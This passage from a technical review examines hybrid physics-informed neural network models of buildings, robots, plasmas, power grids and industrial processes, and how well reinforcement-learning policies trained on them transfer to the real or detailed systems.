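Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, built a hybrid model in which heating always warms the room. They modelled a bedroom in an experimental apartment in Dübendorf, Switzerland, where water running through ceiling panels provides both heating and cooling. The predicted temperature $T$ is the sum of two parts, $D$ and $E$:

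$$D_{k+1}=D_k+f(D_k,x_k)$$

$$E_{k+1}=E_k+a\,u_k-b\,(T_k-T^{\text{out}}_k)-c\,(T_k-T^{\text{next}}_k)$$

The function $f$ is a recurrent neural network whose inputs $x$ are the sunshine and the time. The linear module $E$ tracks energy by adding the heating power $u$, which is negative for cooling, and subtracting the heat lost to the outside and to the room next door. Cooling uses the coefficient $d$ instead of $a$. The team fitted the network and the coefficients together.

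The sign conditions are that $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are positive and that $b+c$ is less than 1. To see why they are enough, add the two equations:

$$T_{k+1}=(1-b-c)\,T_k+f(D_k,x_k)+a\,u_k+b\,T^{\text{out}}_k+c\,T^{\text{next}}_k$$

An extra unit of heating raises the next temperature by $a$. It leaves $f$ unchanged, because neither $D$ nor $x$ depends on the heating. At each later step a fraction $1-b-c$ of the extra warmth remains, so after $i$ steps the effect is:

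$$\frac{\partial T_{k+i}}{\partial u_k}=a\,(1-b-c)^{\,i-1}>0$$

The team started the fit from two rules of thumb: full power warms the room by 1 °C in two hours, and a room 25 °C warmer than the outside or the next room loses 1.5 °C in six hours. The constructed room uses the same figures. For 15-minute steps, these figures give $a = 0.125$ and $b = c = 0.0025$. With these values, fifteen minutes at full power warms the room by 0.125 °C at once and leaves it about 0.08 °C warmer a day later.

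In a parallel hybrid like this one, the network's corrections can make the model's predictions violate physics. Withholding the heating power from the network still guarantees that the model responds to heating in the right direction, however badly the network predicts everything else. The same is true of the outside temperature and the temperature next door. It isn't true of sunshine, which enters through $f$, but a controller can't change the sunshine.

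### What three years of data could and could not fix

For comparison, Di Natale and colleagues trained a data-driven model, an ordinary recurrent network that received all the inputs together. In their example, it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on.

The surrogates' prediction errors, even on validation data, gave little indication that their response to control actions was wrong. Over several training runs, the surrogate's average error on the training data was less than half the hybrid's (0.85 against 2.05, in thousandths of a squared scaled unit). On validation data, the surrogate's average error was higher than the hybrid's (2.10 against 1.78), but the best surrogate's error was 1.77, lower than the errors of two of the six hybrids.

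The team also compared their best hybrid with a resistance-capacitance model, a standard physical model that treats the room as a store of heat and its walls as resistances to heat flow. These are the average errors:

| Time ahead | Resistance-capacitance model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.19 °C | 0.31 °C |
| 6 hours | 0.58 °C | 0.55 °C |
| 24 hours | 0.93 °C | 0.77 °C |
| 72 hours | 1.48 °C | 0.88 °C |

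The hybrid's error after three days is 40% lower than the physical model's. Some of that advantage probably comes from the fitting method, because the team fitted the hybrid over whole three-day runs and the physical model one step at a time. They also used the same validation data to select the hybrid and to compare the two models, and they acknowledge that a better physical model may exist.

The fitted coefficients matter more for training a policy. In the hybrid the team examined most closely, the heating coefficient ended 0.5% above its starting value and the cooling coefficient 1.5% below. Among six hybrids trained from different random starts, only two moved their coefficients substantially, by at most 10 to 15%, and those two predicted worst. The rules of thumb may have been very good, but the coefficients would also stay near their starting values if the records contained too little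 information to correct them, as with $\theta$. Di Natale and colleagues say it remains unclear why the coefficients end where they do, and that unrealistic starting values can give much worse models. The structure guarantees the direction of the response, but the size of the response may be little more than the engineer's first estimate.

### Penalties and corrections in three rooms

In *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022), the team extended the model to both bedrooms and the living room and compared it with several alternatives on more than 750 three-day runs. The table gives the average error and what each model predicted when the heating or cooling changed:

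| Model | Error | Control response |
|---|---|---|
| Linear physical model | 1.79 °C | Right direction, almost no effect |
| Linear model plus a network that receives the power | 1.79 °C | Large, often in the wrong direction |
| Linear model plus a network that does not | 1.50 °C | Same as the linear model |
| Data-driven surrogate | 1.27 °C | Almost none, sometimes in the wrong direction |
| Surrogate with a soft constraint | 1.37 °C | Almost none, sometimes in the wrong direction |
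| Physically consistent networks (three versions) | 1.17–1.25 °C | Right direction, clear effect |

The surrogate predicted nearly as well as the physically consistent networks, although it gave almost the same temperatures for heating, cooling and no power. Di Natale and colleagues suggest two reasons. Windows cover the apartment's whole east side, so the sun drives much of the temperature. The apartment's past controllers also all aimed for the same comfortable range and reacted to the weather in similar ways. The surrogate may therefore have learned how the room behaves under those controllers, which would help it predict the old records but make it useless for training a replacement controller.

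The soft constraint penalised the surrogate during fitting whenever more heating or warmer weather lowered the temperature at the end of a run. When the team later checked more than two million responses, wrong-way responses were smaller but as common as before. A likely reason is that the network could avoid the penalty either by correcting the direction of its response to heating or by shrinking that response to zero. The team tried only one penalty weight, and another might have worked better.

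Gokhale, Claessens and Develder (2021), in *Physics Informed Neural Networks for Control Oriented Thermal Modeling of Buildings*, report more success with a soft constraint. Their penalty measures how far the predictions depart from a simple energy balance that includes the heat stored in walls and furniture. They found that their networks needed less training data than ordinary ones and predicted more accurately over long horizons. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Gokhale and colleagues judged their networks by prediction accuracy, which can improve without the control response becoming correct. An energy balance also specifies how much a unit of heat should warm the room, which a penalty on direction does not.

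The two corrected linear models show that a hybrid can get the control response wrong too. When the correcting network received the heating power, it often reversed the linear physical model's response. Withholding the power prevented this and reduced the error from 1.79 to 1.50 °C. But that hybrid kept the linear model's response, which was in the right direction but far too small to be useful. The linear model's coefficients were all positive, so testing the direction of the response would not have revealed the problem.

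Here the hard constraint cost no accuracy. The lead over the surrogate is small, however, and comes from a single apartment.

### Policies trained on the apartment model

The same group then used a model of this kind as a training environment in *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022). They trained ten policies, from different random starts, to set the bedroom's heating or cooling power every 15 minutes. The reward fell as energy use rose and as the temperature moved further outside a comfort range, which narrowed at night. Using one kilowatt lowered the reward as much as being 0.5 °C outside the range.

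The model's structure let the team compare the policies with an unusually strict benchmark, the best possible heating schedule for someone who knows the coming weather exactly. Since $f$ doesn't depend on the heating, they could compute the network's part of each run in advance and find this schedule by linear programming, because the rest of the problem is linear. The ten policies' median energy use was about the same as the ideal schedule's, and their median comfort violation was a little over 20% higher. They did better than two thermostat rules on both measures, though one of the ten was clearly worse than the rest.

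These results measure how close the policies came to the best return in the model. The team tested the policies in the same model they were trained in, so the return gap is unknown. The study includes no trial in the apartment and no policy trained on an ordinary network.

The policies learned to start heating before the evening, when the lower comfort limit rises from 21 to 23 °C. The right starting time depends on how strongly the room temperature responds to heating. By the rule of thumb, warming the room by two degrees takes four hours at full power if nothing else warms or cools it. If the real panels were half as strong, it would take eight hours, and a policy that had learned to start four hours ahead would leave the room cold for much of the evening.

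The team's tests of the reward suggest how much a larger error might matter. When they quadrupled the price of energy, the policy used very little of it and improved comfort only slightly over the thermostat rules. At eight times the original price, the policy used no energy. If a model understates the effect of heating eightfold, each degree of warming takes eight times as much energy in the model. Training on it could therefore also produce a policy that leaves the heating off, even though the model correctly predicts that heating raises the temperature.

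### The Syracuse office

Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured control responses directly and then tried a policy in a real room, a student office in Syracuse, New York. Their hybrid predicts the change in temperature over 15 minutes:

$$T_{k+1}=T_k+f_A\big(f_B(u_k)+f_E(T_k,w_k)\big)$$

The network $f_B$ estimates the effect of heating or cooling power. A second network, $f_E$, estimates the heat from weather, occupants and other sources $w$, and $f_A$ converts the total into a change in temperature. The hard constraint keeps every weight in $f_A$ and $f_B$ positive, so more heating can't lower the next temperature.

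To test each model, the researchers replaced the recorded power with fixed levels from 4 kilowatts of cooling to 4 kilowatts of heating and added up every degree by which the predicted temperature moved the wrong way. They compared an ordinary recurrent network with four versions of the hybrid, which had the positive weights, an extra term in the fitting loss, both, or neither. They trained each model 30 times on between 7 and 300 days of data and tested it on August 2024.

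In the two-week example that Jiang and colleagues show, the ordinary network had an average error of 0.38 °C and the full hybrid 0.41 °C. The ordinary network was also slightly more accurate in general, though the most accurate model was a hybrid. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the constraints, which leave fewer possible models to choose from.

The responses differed much more. Hybrids with positive weights had zero violations in every run, but the constraint guarantees this, so the result confirms only that the constraint works, not that the model learned the office's real response. The ordinary network had violations, and they grew with more training data. Jiang and colleagues think that changing weather patterns made it harder for the network to isolate the effect of each input. Longer records also include more seasons, and across seasons cooling coincides with warm rooms and heating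 with cold ones, even though cooling lowers the room temperature and heating raises it.

Some of the physical knowledge didn't consistently help. Splitting the network into modules without constraining the weights to be positive made the responses worse with 7 days of data and better with longer records. The extra loss term penalised errors in the change from one reading to the next, to make the network follow the effects of heating and cooling more closely, but it made the responses worse in most cases. This term is a modelling rule of thumb, not a physical law, so the result is weak evidence about penalties based on an energy balance.

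A few of the ordinary networks passed the test with no violations, and Jiang and colleagues accept that such a network could be used to train a policy. However, they found these networks only after repeated attempts. During training, the prediction error stabilized while the violations kept fluctuating, so an engineer could not have identified a good network by its accuracy.

For the trial, they trained a policy on the hybrid to control the airflow, the share of outdoor air and the temperature of the supplied air. They compared it with ASHRAE Guideline 36, a published set of rules for running such systems. The policy reduced the load on the heating and cooling coils by 31.4%, mainly by using cold outdoor air. The daily temperature violation fell from 1.04 to 0.07 degree-hours. They didn't test a policy trained on the ordinary network, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement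 came from the hybrid model.

The policy also made two kinds of mistake. In one, on 11 February, it kept cooling an office that had not reached its upper temperature limit, because the first model predicted too warm a room. That model was trained on data from before January 2025, when heat lamps replaced the students who had moved out, and the lamps gave off less heat than the model predicted. The model's response to cooling was in the right direction throughout. The error was in $f_E$, the part of the model that no constraint covered.

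Jiang and colleagues retrained the model and the policy on data from after the change, which covered about a month of winter weather. On 11 March, a much warmer day, the office temperature rose above its upper limit and the policy switched the cooling off. The policy had been trained in a model where cooling always cools the office, but never on a warm afternoon. Jiang and colleagues then kept the model and retrained only the policy, using all the weather in their records. After that, the temperature stayed close to the upper limit without unnecessary cooling.

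### Measuring the size of the response

Jiang and colleagues say that their test checks the direction of the response but not its size. Under the test's formula, a model that predicts the same temperature at every power level has no violations. One of their ordinary networks had zero violations even though they call its response unrealistic. They propose comparing the model with measurements from the real room at different levels of heating.

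Process engineers call this a step test, and even a short one can be very informative because the heating no longer depends on the weather. Suppose the constructed room is at 22 °C, the air outside is at −3 °C, and someone sets the heating to full power for two hours. The room warms by about 0.5 °C. The model with $\theta = 0.5$ predicts half that rise, the model with $\theta = 0$ predicts no change, and the model with $\theta = -1$ predicts a fall of 0.5 °C. Years of thermostat records could not distinguish these models. On a reactor, though, a safe step test has to be small, so it measures the response only near the normal settings.

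The building researchers' rule about direction doesn't transfer directly to a reactor that gives off heat. A short burst of warmer coolant heats the tank, which uses up substance A faster. With less A left to react, the tank later releases less heat and can end up cooler than it would have been without the burst. A hard constraint that made warmer coolant raise the temperature at every later time would exclude this real behaviour. In a serial hybrid, the cooling term sets only the immediate direction of the temperature change, and the balances determine how the temperature responds after that.

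Those balances can also help determine the size of the response. Every coefficient of the constructed room was adjustable, so scaling them all by $\theta$ did not affect the fit. In a reactor, however, the engineer knows the flow, measures the feed, and can usually look up the heat of reaction. If the tank stays at a constant temperature while the feed cools it by 1 kelvin per minute and the reaction, calculated from the mass balance, warms it by 4, the coolant must be removing 3 kelvin per minute. If the coolant is 30 kelvin colder than the tank, each kelvin of coolant temperature changes the cooling rate by 0.1 kelvin per minute. The engineer can therefore calculate the strength of the cooling from steady records, without a step test.

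Errors in the known terms carry over into the calculation. If the heat of reaction is 10% too high, the estimated cooling is about 13% too strong. The calculation also covers only the first part of the response. The reaction speeds up as the tank warms, and records from a tank that stayed at one temperature don't show by how much.

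## What policies trained on hybrid models have done

An engineer can check how a model extrapolates and how it responds to control actions before training a policy on it. Some errors will remain, and to find out whether a policy relies on them, the engineer has to run it in the plant. The Syracuse group trained a policy and ran it in a real office, but didn't compare it with one trained on an ordinary network. A few other groups have made that comparison on a robot and on simulated systems, and some have trained policies on hybrid models of industrial processes.

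### The comparison that would settle the question

To compare hybrid and data-driven surrogates, researchers can fit both to the same logs from one plant and tune them with equal effort. They can then train policies on both with the same algorithm, reward, starting states and number of steps, run every policy in the plant, and compare the gaps between surrogate and plant returns. They also need to report the plant returns, because a policy that does nothing useful can have a very small gap.

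A second measurement is how badly the model breaks physical laws during the policy's own simulated runs. In a flow reactor with a constant feed, the material balance fixes what a conserved total should be one step later. The violation at step $k$ is therefore:

$$v_k=\Big|\,w^\top\hat c_{k+1}-w^\top c_{in}-\big(w^\top\hat c_k-w^\top c_{in}\big)e^{-Dh}\Big|$$

Here $\hat c$ is the vector of predicted concentrations, $h$ is the length of a step and $D$ is the dilution rate during that step. Negative concentrations must be counted separately. For a serial hybrid with correct stoichiometry, $v_k$ is zero whatever its network outputs, so $v_k$ is informative only about the surrogate, where it helps explain the return gap.

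In the constructed reactor, the surrogate overstated the plant's output by 0.7 moles of B per litre, and a mass balance would have removed only 0.3 of that. If the surrogates in a real comparison had large return gaps but few violations, any advantage of the hybrid would have to come from better extrapolation.

Two more models would help separate the explanations. One is a surrogate whose predictions are projected onto the balances, so it meets the hard constraints but must learn everything else from data. The other is a first-principles model with fitted constants, and comparing the hybrid with it would show whether the hybrid's network adds anything.

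The "plant" in such a test will usually be a detailed simulator, for reasons of cost and safety. This is acceptable if the simulator includes effects that the hybrid's equations leave out, such as a side reaction. If the engineer copies the hybrid's equations from the simulator, the hybrid is built on perfect knowledge of the plant, which nobody has of a real one. The logs should come from ordinary operation, because random test signals would remove the problem that thermostat records cause for the surrogate. Nobody should use the simulated plant to pick the best policy or decide when to stop training, since the operator of a real plant couldn't allow hundreds of trial runs.

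The test also needs repeats at two levels. Networks fitted to the same logs from different random starts have different errors, and policies trained on the same network exploit them differently. Suppose the plant return varies with standard deviation $\sigma_m$ between models and $\sigma_p$ between policies trained on one model. The average over $M$ models with $P$ policies each then has a standard error of:

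$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{MP}}$$

If the standard deviation is 1 both between models and between policies trained on the same model, training 50 policies on each of three models gives a standard error of 0.58, while training 10 on each of fifteen gives 0.27 with the same 150 runs.

None of the studies below meets all of these conditions, but three of them trained policies on both a physics-based model and data-driven ones.

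### The ball-in-a-cup robot

In the best-controlled of the three experiments, a robot arm had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Lutter and colleagues trained the policies entirely on models, then tested them on the robot.

The arm moved quickly for 40 seconds to provide data on the arm itself, then slowly for five 40-second runs so that the ball swung without touching anything. These four minutes of data contained no swing-up, so every model fitted to them had to extrapolate.

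The physics model represented the arm as a chain of rigid bodies and the ball as a point mass that the string keeps within a fixed distance of the cup. The researchers fitted the model's constants, including the string's length and the cup's position relative to the arm's last joint. They compared this fitted model with a feedforward network, a recurrent network and the same physics model with measured constants.

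The researchers gave the networks several advantages. The networks had to predict only the ball's acceleration, not the arm's movement. They also trained on all the data recorded during tests of the physics model, including successful catches. Their policies trained on the true reward, whereas the physics model's reward depended on its own estimate of the cup's position.

The training algorithm, episodic relative entropy policy search, tries out many complete arm movements in the model. It then shifts towards the ones that earned the most, with a limit on how far each update can go. These are the success rates with a 40-centimetre string:

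| Model used for training | In a separate simulator | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0% | 0% |
| Feedforward network | 0% | 0% |
| Physics, measured constants | 64% | 0% |
| Physics, fitted constants | 52% | 60% |

In the simulator, the researchers tried 150 seeds on ten networks of each kind (another passage gives the number as fifteen), and no policy succeeded. In the networks' predictions, the ball almost immediately moved to places the string would not allow. Its predicted motion there was erratic, and the optimiser found movements after which the ball teleported into the cup. On the robot, the feedforward network's policies made movements that did not resemble a swing-up.

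This is a clear case of model exploitation, caused by physically impossible predictions. The policies trained on the fitted physics model produced feasible movements, but the ball sometimes bounced off the rim of the cup because the model's predictions were physically possible but wrong.

The 60% success rate covers only the best ten of 50 seeds. If the researchers ranked the seeds by their reward on the robot, there may have been few successes among the other 40. The best policy succeeded in 90% of repeated attempts. With a 35-centimetre string, only 30% of the best ten succeeded.

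The right structure was not enough to make a physics model work on the robot. Both physics models included the constraint that the string can't stretch, and the policies trained on them did about equally well in the simulator. On the robot, the policy trained on the model with measured constants never succeeded, because the ball always overshot and hit the arm. The other model's constants were fitted to the robot's own movements, which may have partly made up for effects that the equations omit, such as friction in the cable drives.

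The winner was a first-principles model with a few fitted constants and no neural network, so the study is strong evidence about physical structure but only indirect evidence about hybrids. The task also favours physical structure more than most plants would. A swing-up keeps the string taut, so the policy has to work at a physical limit, where a small prediction error can put the ball farther out than the string allows. A reactor that converts little of its feed operates far from any such limit, so a surrogate of it could be very wrong without predicting anything impossible.

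### Neural networks inside the robot's equations

*A Differentiable Newton-Euler Algorithm for Real-World Robotics* (Lutter, Silberbauer and colleagues, 2021) reports the same policy results and adds an experiment with true hybrids. The researchers modelled two simple machines, a cart balancing a pole and a rotating pendulum, with rigid-body equations plus a learned component for the motor and friction. Two of the versions were:

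$$\text{friction network: } \tau=\tau_d-\operatorname{sign}(\dot q)\,|N(q,\dot q;w)| \qquad\quad \text{free network: } \tau=\tau_d+N(q,\dot q;w)$$

The commanded torque is $\tau_d$, the torque that reaches the joint is $\tau$, and $q$ and $\dot q$ are the joint's position and speed. Power is torque times speed, so the friction network contributes $-|\dot q|\,|N|$, which is never positive and can only take energy out of the machine. The free network contributes $\dot q N$, which can have either sign, so it can add or remove energy.

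All the models predicted accurately for about the same length of time. After that, models with a free network often gained energy that had no physical source, in some cases even when the researchers had fitted them to perfect simulated measurements, and many of their predictions grew without bound. Predictions with the friction network stayed within the range of the training data. A test of short-term accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, but a policy trained over long runs could exploit the false energy, for instance to swing up the pole.

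Lutter and colleagues did not train policies on these hybrids, so the experiment shows only that exploitation was possible. They go further in their conclusion, writing that the long-term predictions of their physics models "cannot be exploited". Their robot trials don't support so strong a claim, because most of the best policies failed with the shortest string even though their movements were feasible.

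### Laser plasma and turbulence

*Multi-fidelity Reinforcement Learning Control for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison involving a neural hybrid model on two simulated, unstable physical systems. The first is a plasma hit by a laser. Part of the laser's energy scatters back out, which is a problem for fusion experiments, and the policy shapes the pulses that drive the laser wave to limit this scattering.

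The plant is a detailed simulation that follows three interacting waves at 100 points in space. The simplified physics keeps only the average of each wave over space, which makes it cheap but inaccurate. The hybrid adds a network's output to each equation. For the laser wave $u_0$ and the scattered light $u_1$:

$$\frac{du_0}{dt}=-u_1u_2+S_0+N_1 \qquad\qquad \frac{du_1}{dt}=u_0u_2^*+N_2$$

$S_0$ is the source that the policy controls, $u_2$ is the wave in the plasma, and the asterisk marks a complex conjugate. Without the networks, the terms that couple the waves cancel in the sum of the squared amplitudes, much as the reaction rate cancels in a conserved total:

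$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(|u_0|^2+|u_1|^2\big)=2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(u_0^*S_0\big)+2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(u_0^*N_1+u_1^*N_2\big)$$

The last term is the networks' contribution, which can be nonzero, so this hybrid has no hard constraint on the total. That is reasonable here because the detailed equations conserve the average of the squares, while the simplified ones track only the averages, so a hard constraint on the simplified total would be incorrect.

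Sun and colleagues fitted the networks to 480 combinations of starting conditions and source terms. They then trained policies with TD3, an algorithm that learns two estimates of each action's value and trusts the lower one, which guards against overestimates. For comparison, they trained policies on the simplified physics alone and on two data-driven surrogates. One was a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and the other was a SIREN, a network built from sine functions. The table gives the results for policies that could see the recent history of the system:

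| Training environment | Energy at the spectrum's peaks | Divergence from the detailed simulation's spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation | 2.06 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 2.38 | 0.009 |
| Transformer | 3.55 | 0.044 |
| SIREN | 5.08 | 0.130 |
| Simplified physics only | 33.26 | 0.149 |

The hybrid's network is also a SIREN, so the second and fourth rows come close to comparing the same kind of network with and without physics. Adding the simplified equations cut the excess over the detailed simulation from 3.02 to 0.32, but the same equations without a network gave by far the highest peak energy. Physics alone was enough on the robot because the equations included the string, which was the part that mattered. The simplified plasma equations left out variation in space, so the network had to supply its effect.

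It isn't clear from the paper whether each row gives the policy's result in the detailed simulation or in the environment where it trained. If the latter, the table shows how closely the environments resemble each other but provides little evidence about transfer. Sun and colleagues do apply the hybrid-trained control signal to the detailed simulation. The two spectra match closely, although the individual trajectories drift apart, which is unavoidable in a chaotic system. A return gap would still be meaningful in such a system because it compares averages over many runs.

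The second system is a one-dimensional equation that mimics turbulence. The hybrid solves it on a coarse grid and uses a network to model the effect of motions too small for the grid. The divergence between the hybrid's spectrum and the detailed simulation's was about 1/56 of the Transformer's. The physics-only version became unstable and produced no result, but it was a weak baseline because it lacked a formula for the small motions, which engineers normally include when they simulate turbulence on coarse grids.

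### A power grid with a misleadingly accurate surrogate

Cestero, Delle Femine and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to run a small simulated electricity network with a wind farm, a solar plant, three consumers, a battery and a connection to the main grid. Every 15 minutes, the policy sets the output of the two renewable plants and the battery. It loses reward for wasted energy, and much more for overloaded lines and unsafe voltages.

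The data-driven surrogates included a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The researchers fitted each type to two sets of 100,000 simulated steps. One set covered the range of possible states evenly, and the other recorded the results of random actions.

In the physics-informed surrogate, three neural networks learned to solve the simulator's equations for the generators, the battery and the voltages. They were trained to reduce the error in those equations at sampled points, so the equations acted as soft constraints. Known formulas then computed the remaining quantities, including the battery's charge and the reward.

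On test data, XGBoost had the highest $R^2$, with the physics-informed surrogate close behind. But the physics-informed surrogate had the lowest errors along complete runs, under both a trained policy and random actions. The researchers then trained policies on every surrogate with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and scored them in the original simulator. Only the policy trained on the physics-informed surrogate scored much better than random, and it did about as well as one trained on the simulator itself.

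Cestero and colleagues attribute XGBoost's failure to prediction errors that build up over long runs. For example, if a surrogate overstated the battery's charge by 0.1% of its capacity at each step, $R^2$ would hardly fall, but the battery would gain almost 10% of its capacity from nothing over a day, and a full run lasts 31 days. A policy could learn to use this nonexistent energy. Calculating the charge with the known formula prevents this, as long as the network gives the battery's power correctly.

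The result is a good reason not to choose a training environment by its test accuracy. It is weaker evidence for hybrid models, because the physics-informed surrogate had the exact equations of the system used as the plant, whereas a hybrid model is built with incomplete physics. The experiment also compared learning from equations with learning from samples, so it doesn't show what physics adds to the same data.

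The physics-informed environment also needed some samples from the simulator. None of the surrogates could detect grid collapse, so the researchers trained a separate classifier to detect it, using about 137,000 simulator examples. The study doesn't report returns inside the surrogates, so the return gaps are unknown. The failed policies may have exploited errors in the surrogates, or they may have learned nothing from a poor model.

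*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems* (Alsheikhi, Farhadi and Zamanifar, 2026) should not count as a second confirmation, because it describes the same grid, networks and training settings as the earlier paper and reports the same median computing times to the ten-thousandth of a second.

### A stirred-tank reactor

Evidence from process engineering is thinner, and neither of the next two studies compares a hybrid-trained policy with a surrogate-trained one. In *A novel implicit hybrid machine learning model*, University of Utah researchers trained a reinforcement-learning policy for a stirred-tank reactor on the implicit hybrid described earlier, which they had built from 6,000 historical data points. The policy did better than real-time optimisation, a standard method that periodically recalculates the best settings from a model. It did nearly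 as well as a conventional gradient-based optimiser and a policy trained directly on the reactor, which needed more than 60,000 interactions.

The reactor was presumably simulated. On a real reactor with 25-second steps, collecting 6,000 points would take less than two days, while 60,000 interactions would take more than 17 days.

The near-equal performance is encouraging because it means the hybrid's errors did little harm to the policy, but it doesn't show that the physics was responsible. A stirred tank has only a few states and inputs, so 6,000 points might have been enough for an ordinary network too, especially if they covered the settings that the policy ended up using. Fitting such a network to the same points and training one more set of policies on it would have shown whether the physics helped.

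### Hot rolling of steel

The second process study, *A Hybrid Model for Hot Rolling Pass Schedule Design using Reinforcement Learning*, shows how a policy's return changes when the policy is used outside its training model. In hot rolling, a steel slab passes several times between heavy rollers, and each pass makes it thinner and changes the size of the grains in the metal. Kemmerling, Frahm and colleagues trained policies to plan up to five passes. Before each pass, the policy sees the slab's height, temperature and grain size, and chooses the next height and the pause after the pass. The reward penalizes the squared distance from the target height and grain size, and the energy used.

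The plant here is RoCaT, an established rolling simulator from RWTH Aachen University. The hybrid consists of decision-tree models fitted to samples from RoCaT. Their inputs include estimates of quantities such as temperature, rolling force and grain size, calculated with simple physical formulas. No balance equation constrains the output, so the model is a hybrid only in the broad sense and has none of the guarantees of a serial hybrid.

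Adding the physical inputs reduced the average error in grain size from 10.4 to 8.4 micrometres but raised the error in temperature from 2.75 to 3.20 °C.

The researchers trained policies on the hybrid model with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy so that it keeps exploring. After 2,500 steps, the policies earned about as much reward in the hybrid as other policies earned when trained directly on RoCaT. When the researchers moved the hybrid-trained policies to RoCaT, the rewards started well below that level but recovered after 500 more steps of training there.

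The initial drop is a return gap, the only one visible in the process studies covered here. The policies had learned something useful, because they recovered much faster than a new policy learns from scratch, but they needed further training on the target system before use. RoCaT allows that training, but a steel mill would have to roll 500 experimental passes to do it.

Kemmerling and colleagues sampled extreme settings, such as a very large reduction in height, less often than ordinary ones. They reasoned that the model needs to be only accurate enough there for the policy to learn to avoid those settings. This works unless the model wrongly predicts a good result from an extreme reduction, which the policy could then exploit. The sparse data make such an error more likely.

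### What each study can show

The physics-based model performed better than the data-driven surrogates in all three comparisons. But each time the researchers had proposed the physics-based model themselves, and people tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. Lutter and colleagues did the most to offset this, by giving the competing networks extra data and the true reward.

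| Study | Ran on real equipment? | Surrogate-trained policies for comparison? | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutter and colleagues, robot arm | Yes | Yes | Impossible predictions can ruin every policy trained on a network | Whether adding a network to the physics helps |
| Sun and colleagues, plasma and turbulence | No | Yes | A network plus incomplete physics can come closer to the detailed simulation than either alone | The return gap, or the effect of a hard constraint |
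| Cestero and colleagues, power grid | No | Yes | A surrogate with an excellent fit can be useless for training | What happens when the known physics is incomplete |
| *A novel implicit hybrid machine learning model*, stirred tank | Presumably not | No | A hybrid-trained policy can nearly match one trained on the reactor | Whether a surrogate fitted to the same data would do as well |
| Kemmerling and colleagues, hot rolling | No | No | Return can drop on transfer and recover with brief retraining | Whether the physical inputs made the drop smaller |

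Comparing policies trained on the hybrid with policies trained on a data-driven model need not take much computing time. Kemmerling and colleagues had already built the data-driven version of their model and measured its errors, but they trained no policies on it. Training a policy on the hybrid took 0.17 hours. At that speed, training ten policies on each of fifteen hybrids and fifteen data-driven surrogates would take 51 hours. Testing each of the 300 policies on one five-pass schedule in RoCaT would add 26 hours, at about a minute per pass in their setup. The total of 77 hours, plus the time to fit the models, is less than they took to train two policies directly on RoCaT.

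## What hybrid models cost in effort, speed and fit

Training a policy on the hot-rolling hybrid took only about ten minutes. Building a hybrid model usually takes more effort than training a policy on it, since an engineer has to write the equations, find their parameter values and fit the network.

### Engineering effort

A surrogate of the cooled reactor needs plant logs and a choice of variables. A hybrid also needs the tank's volume, the liquid's density and heat capacity, the heat of reaction, and either a value for $UA$ or a way to fit it. The engineer has to decide which reactions belong in the stoichiometric matrix and which terms the network should learn.

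The most detailed account of how long this kind of modelling takes is from the late 1990s and mainly concerns first-principles models. For *A Field Study of the Industrial Modeling Process*, Foss, Lohmann and Marquardt interviewed 16 experienced modellers in Norway and Germany. They estimated that solving a realistic modelling problem takes anywhere from a couple of days to a few months. The modellers said that complete data on physical properties and reaction rates was essential but often missing, so some projects had to start with experiments. Checking the model against the plant also tended to take more work than they had expected.

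One modeller estimated that an empirical model costs about a tenth as much to develop as a mechanistic one. Another said that modelling had taken 90% of the cost of a plant-wide optimisation project. Both figures are individual estimates, and the empirical models the modellers favoured were mostly simple block diagrams, not neural networks. A company also learns less about its process from an empirical model, and Foss and colleagues note that later projects usually can't build on one.

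There seem to be no comparable figures for hybrids, and none of the hybrid-model studies described so far reports person-hours or project length. A hybrid probably takes more effort to build than a surrogate but less than a full mechanistic model, because the engineer can skip the rate law, which is often the hardest part. If the plant already has a simulator for design or operator training, reusing its balances and property data would save much of the work.

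Finding out which terms are unknown takes trial and error. Schweidtmann and colleagues report that researchers have barely begun to develop methods for choosing a hybrid's structure automatically. Rogers and others built three hybrids for the fermentation scale-up described earlier, and the one with the least built-in knowledge didn't fit the data acceptably. A realistic budget therefore allows for building several models.

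### When constraints help or hurt the fit

A model with built-in physics can represent fewer functions than an unconstrained neural network. This makes it less sensitive to noise, but if the physics is wrong, more data will not remove the resulting error.

The constructed reactor shows both effects. Suppose its operators take $n$ samples at one setting, and each reading of A and B has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. A surrogate can do no better than average the readings of B. A hybrid in which A and B must add up to 2 moles per litre has a second estimate of B, which is 2 minus the average reading of A, and it can average the two. Now suppose the true total is only $2-\delta$ because some product escapes through a vent. The hybrid's estimate is then too high by $\delta/2$, and the mean squared errors are:

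$$\text{surrogate: }\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{hybrid: }\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}+\frac{\delta^2}{4}$$

If the balance is right, $\delta$ is zero and the hybrid needs half as many samples for the same accuracy. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the hybrid is more accurate with fewer than 8 samples and less accurate with more than 8. More samples cannot reduce its typical error below 0.025 moles per litre.

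In the building studies, the loss of fit was small, about 0.03 °C in the Syracuse example and zero in the Swiss apartment. The loss can be much larger when the model omits an important mechanism, as with the side reaction that turned B into waste. Lawrence and colleagues caution that engineers shouldn't expect a serial hybrid to outperform a purely mechanistic model if the mechanistic part has the wrong structure.

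### Physical constants that lose their meaning

A hybrid can fit the data well even though its physical constants are wrong. Take a steam-heated vessel like the crystalliser, with a network $g$ that corrects the formula for heat input:

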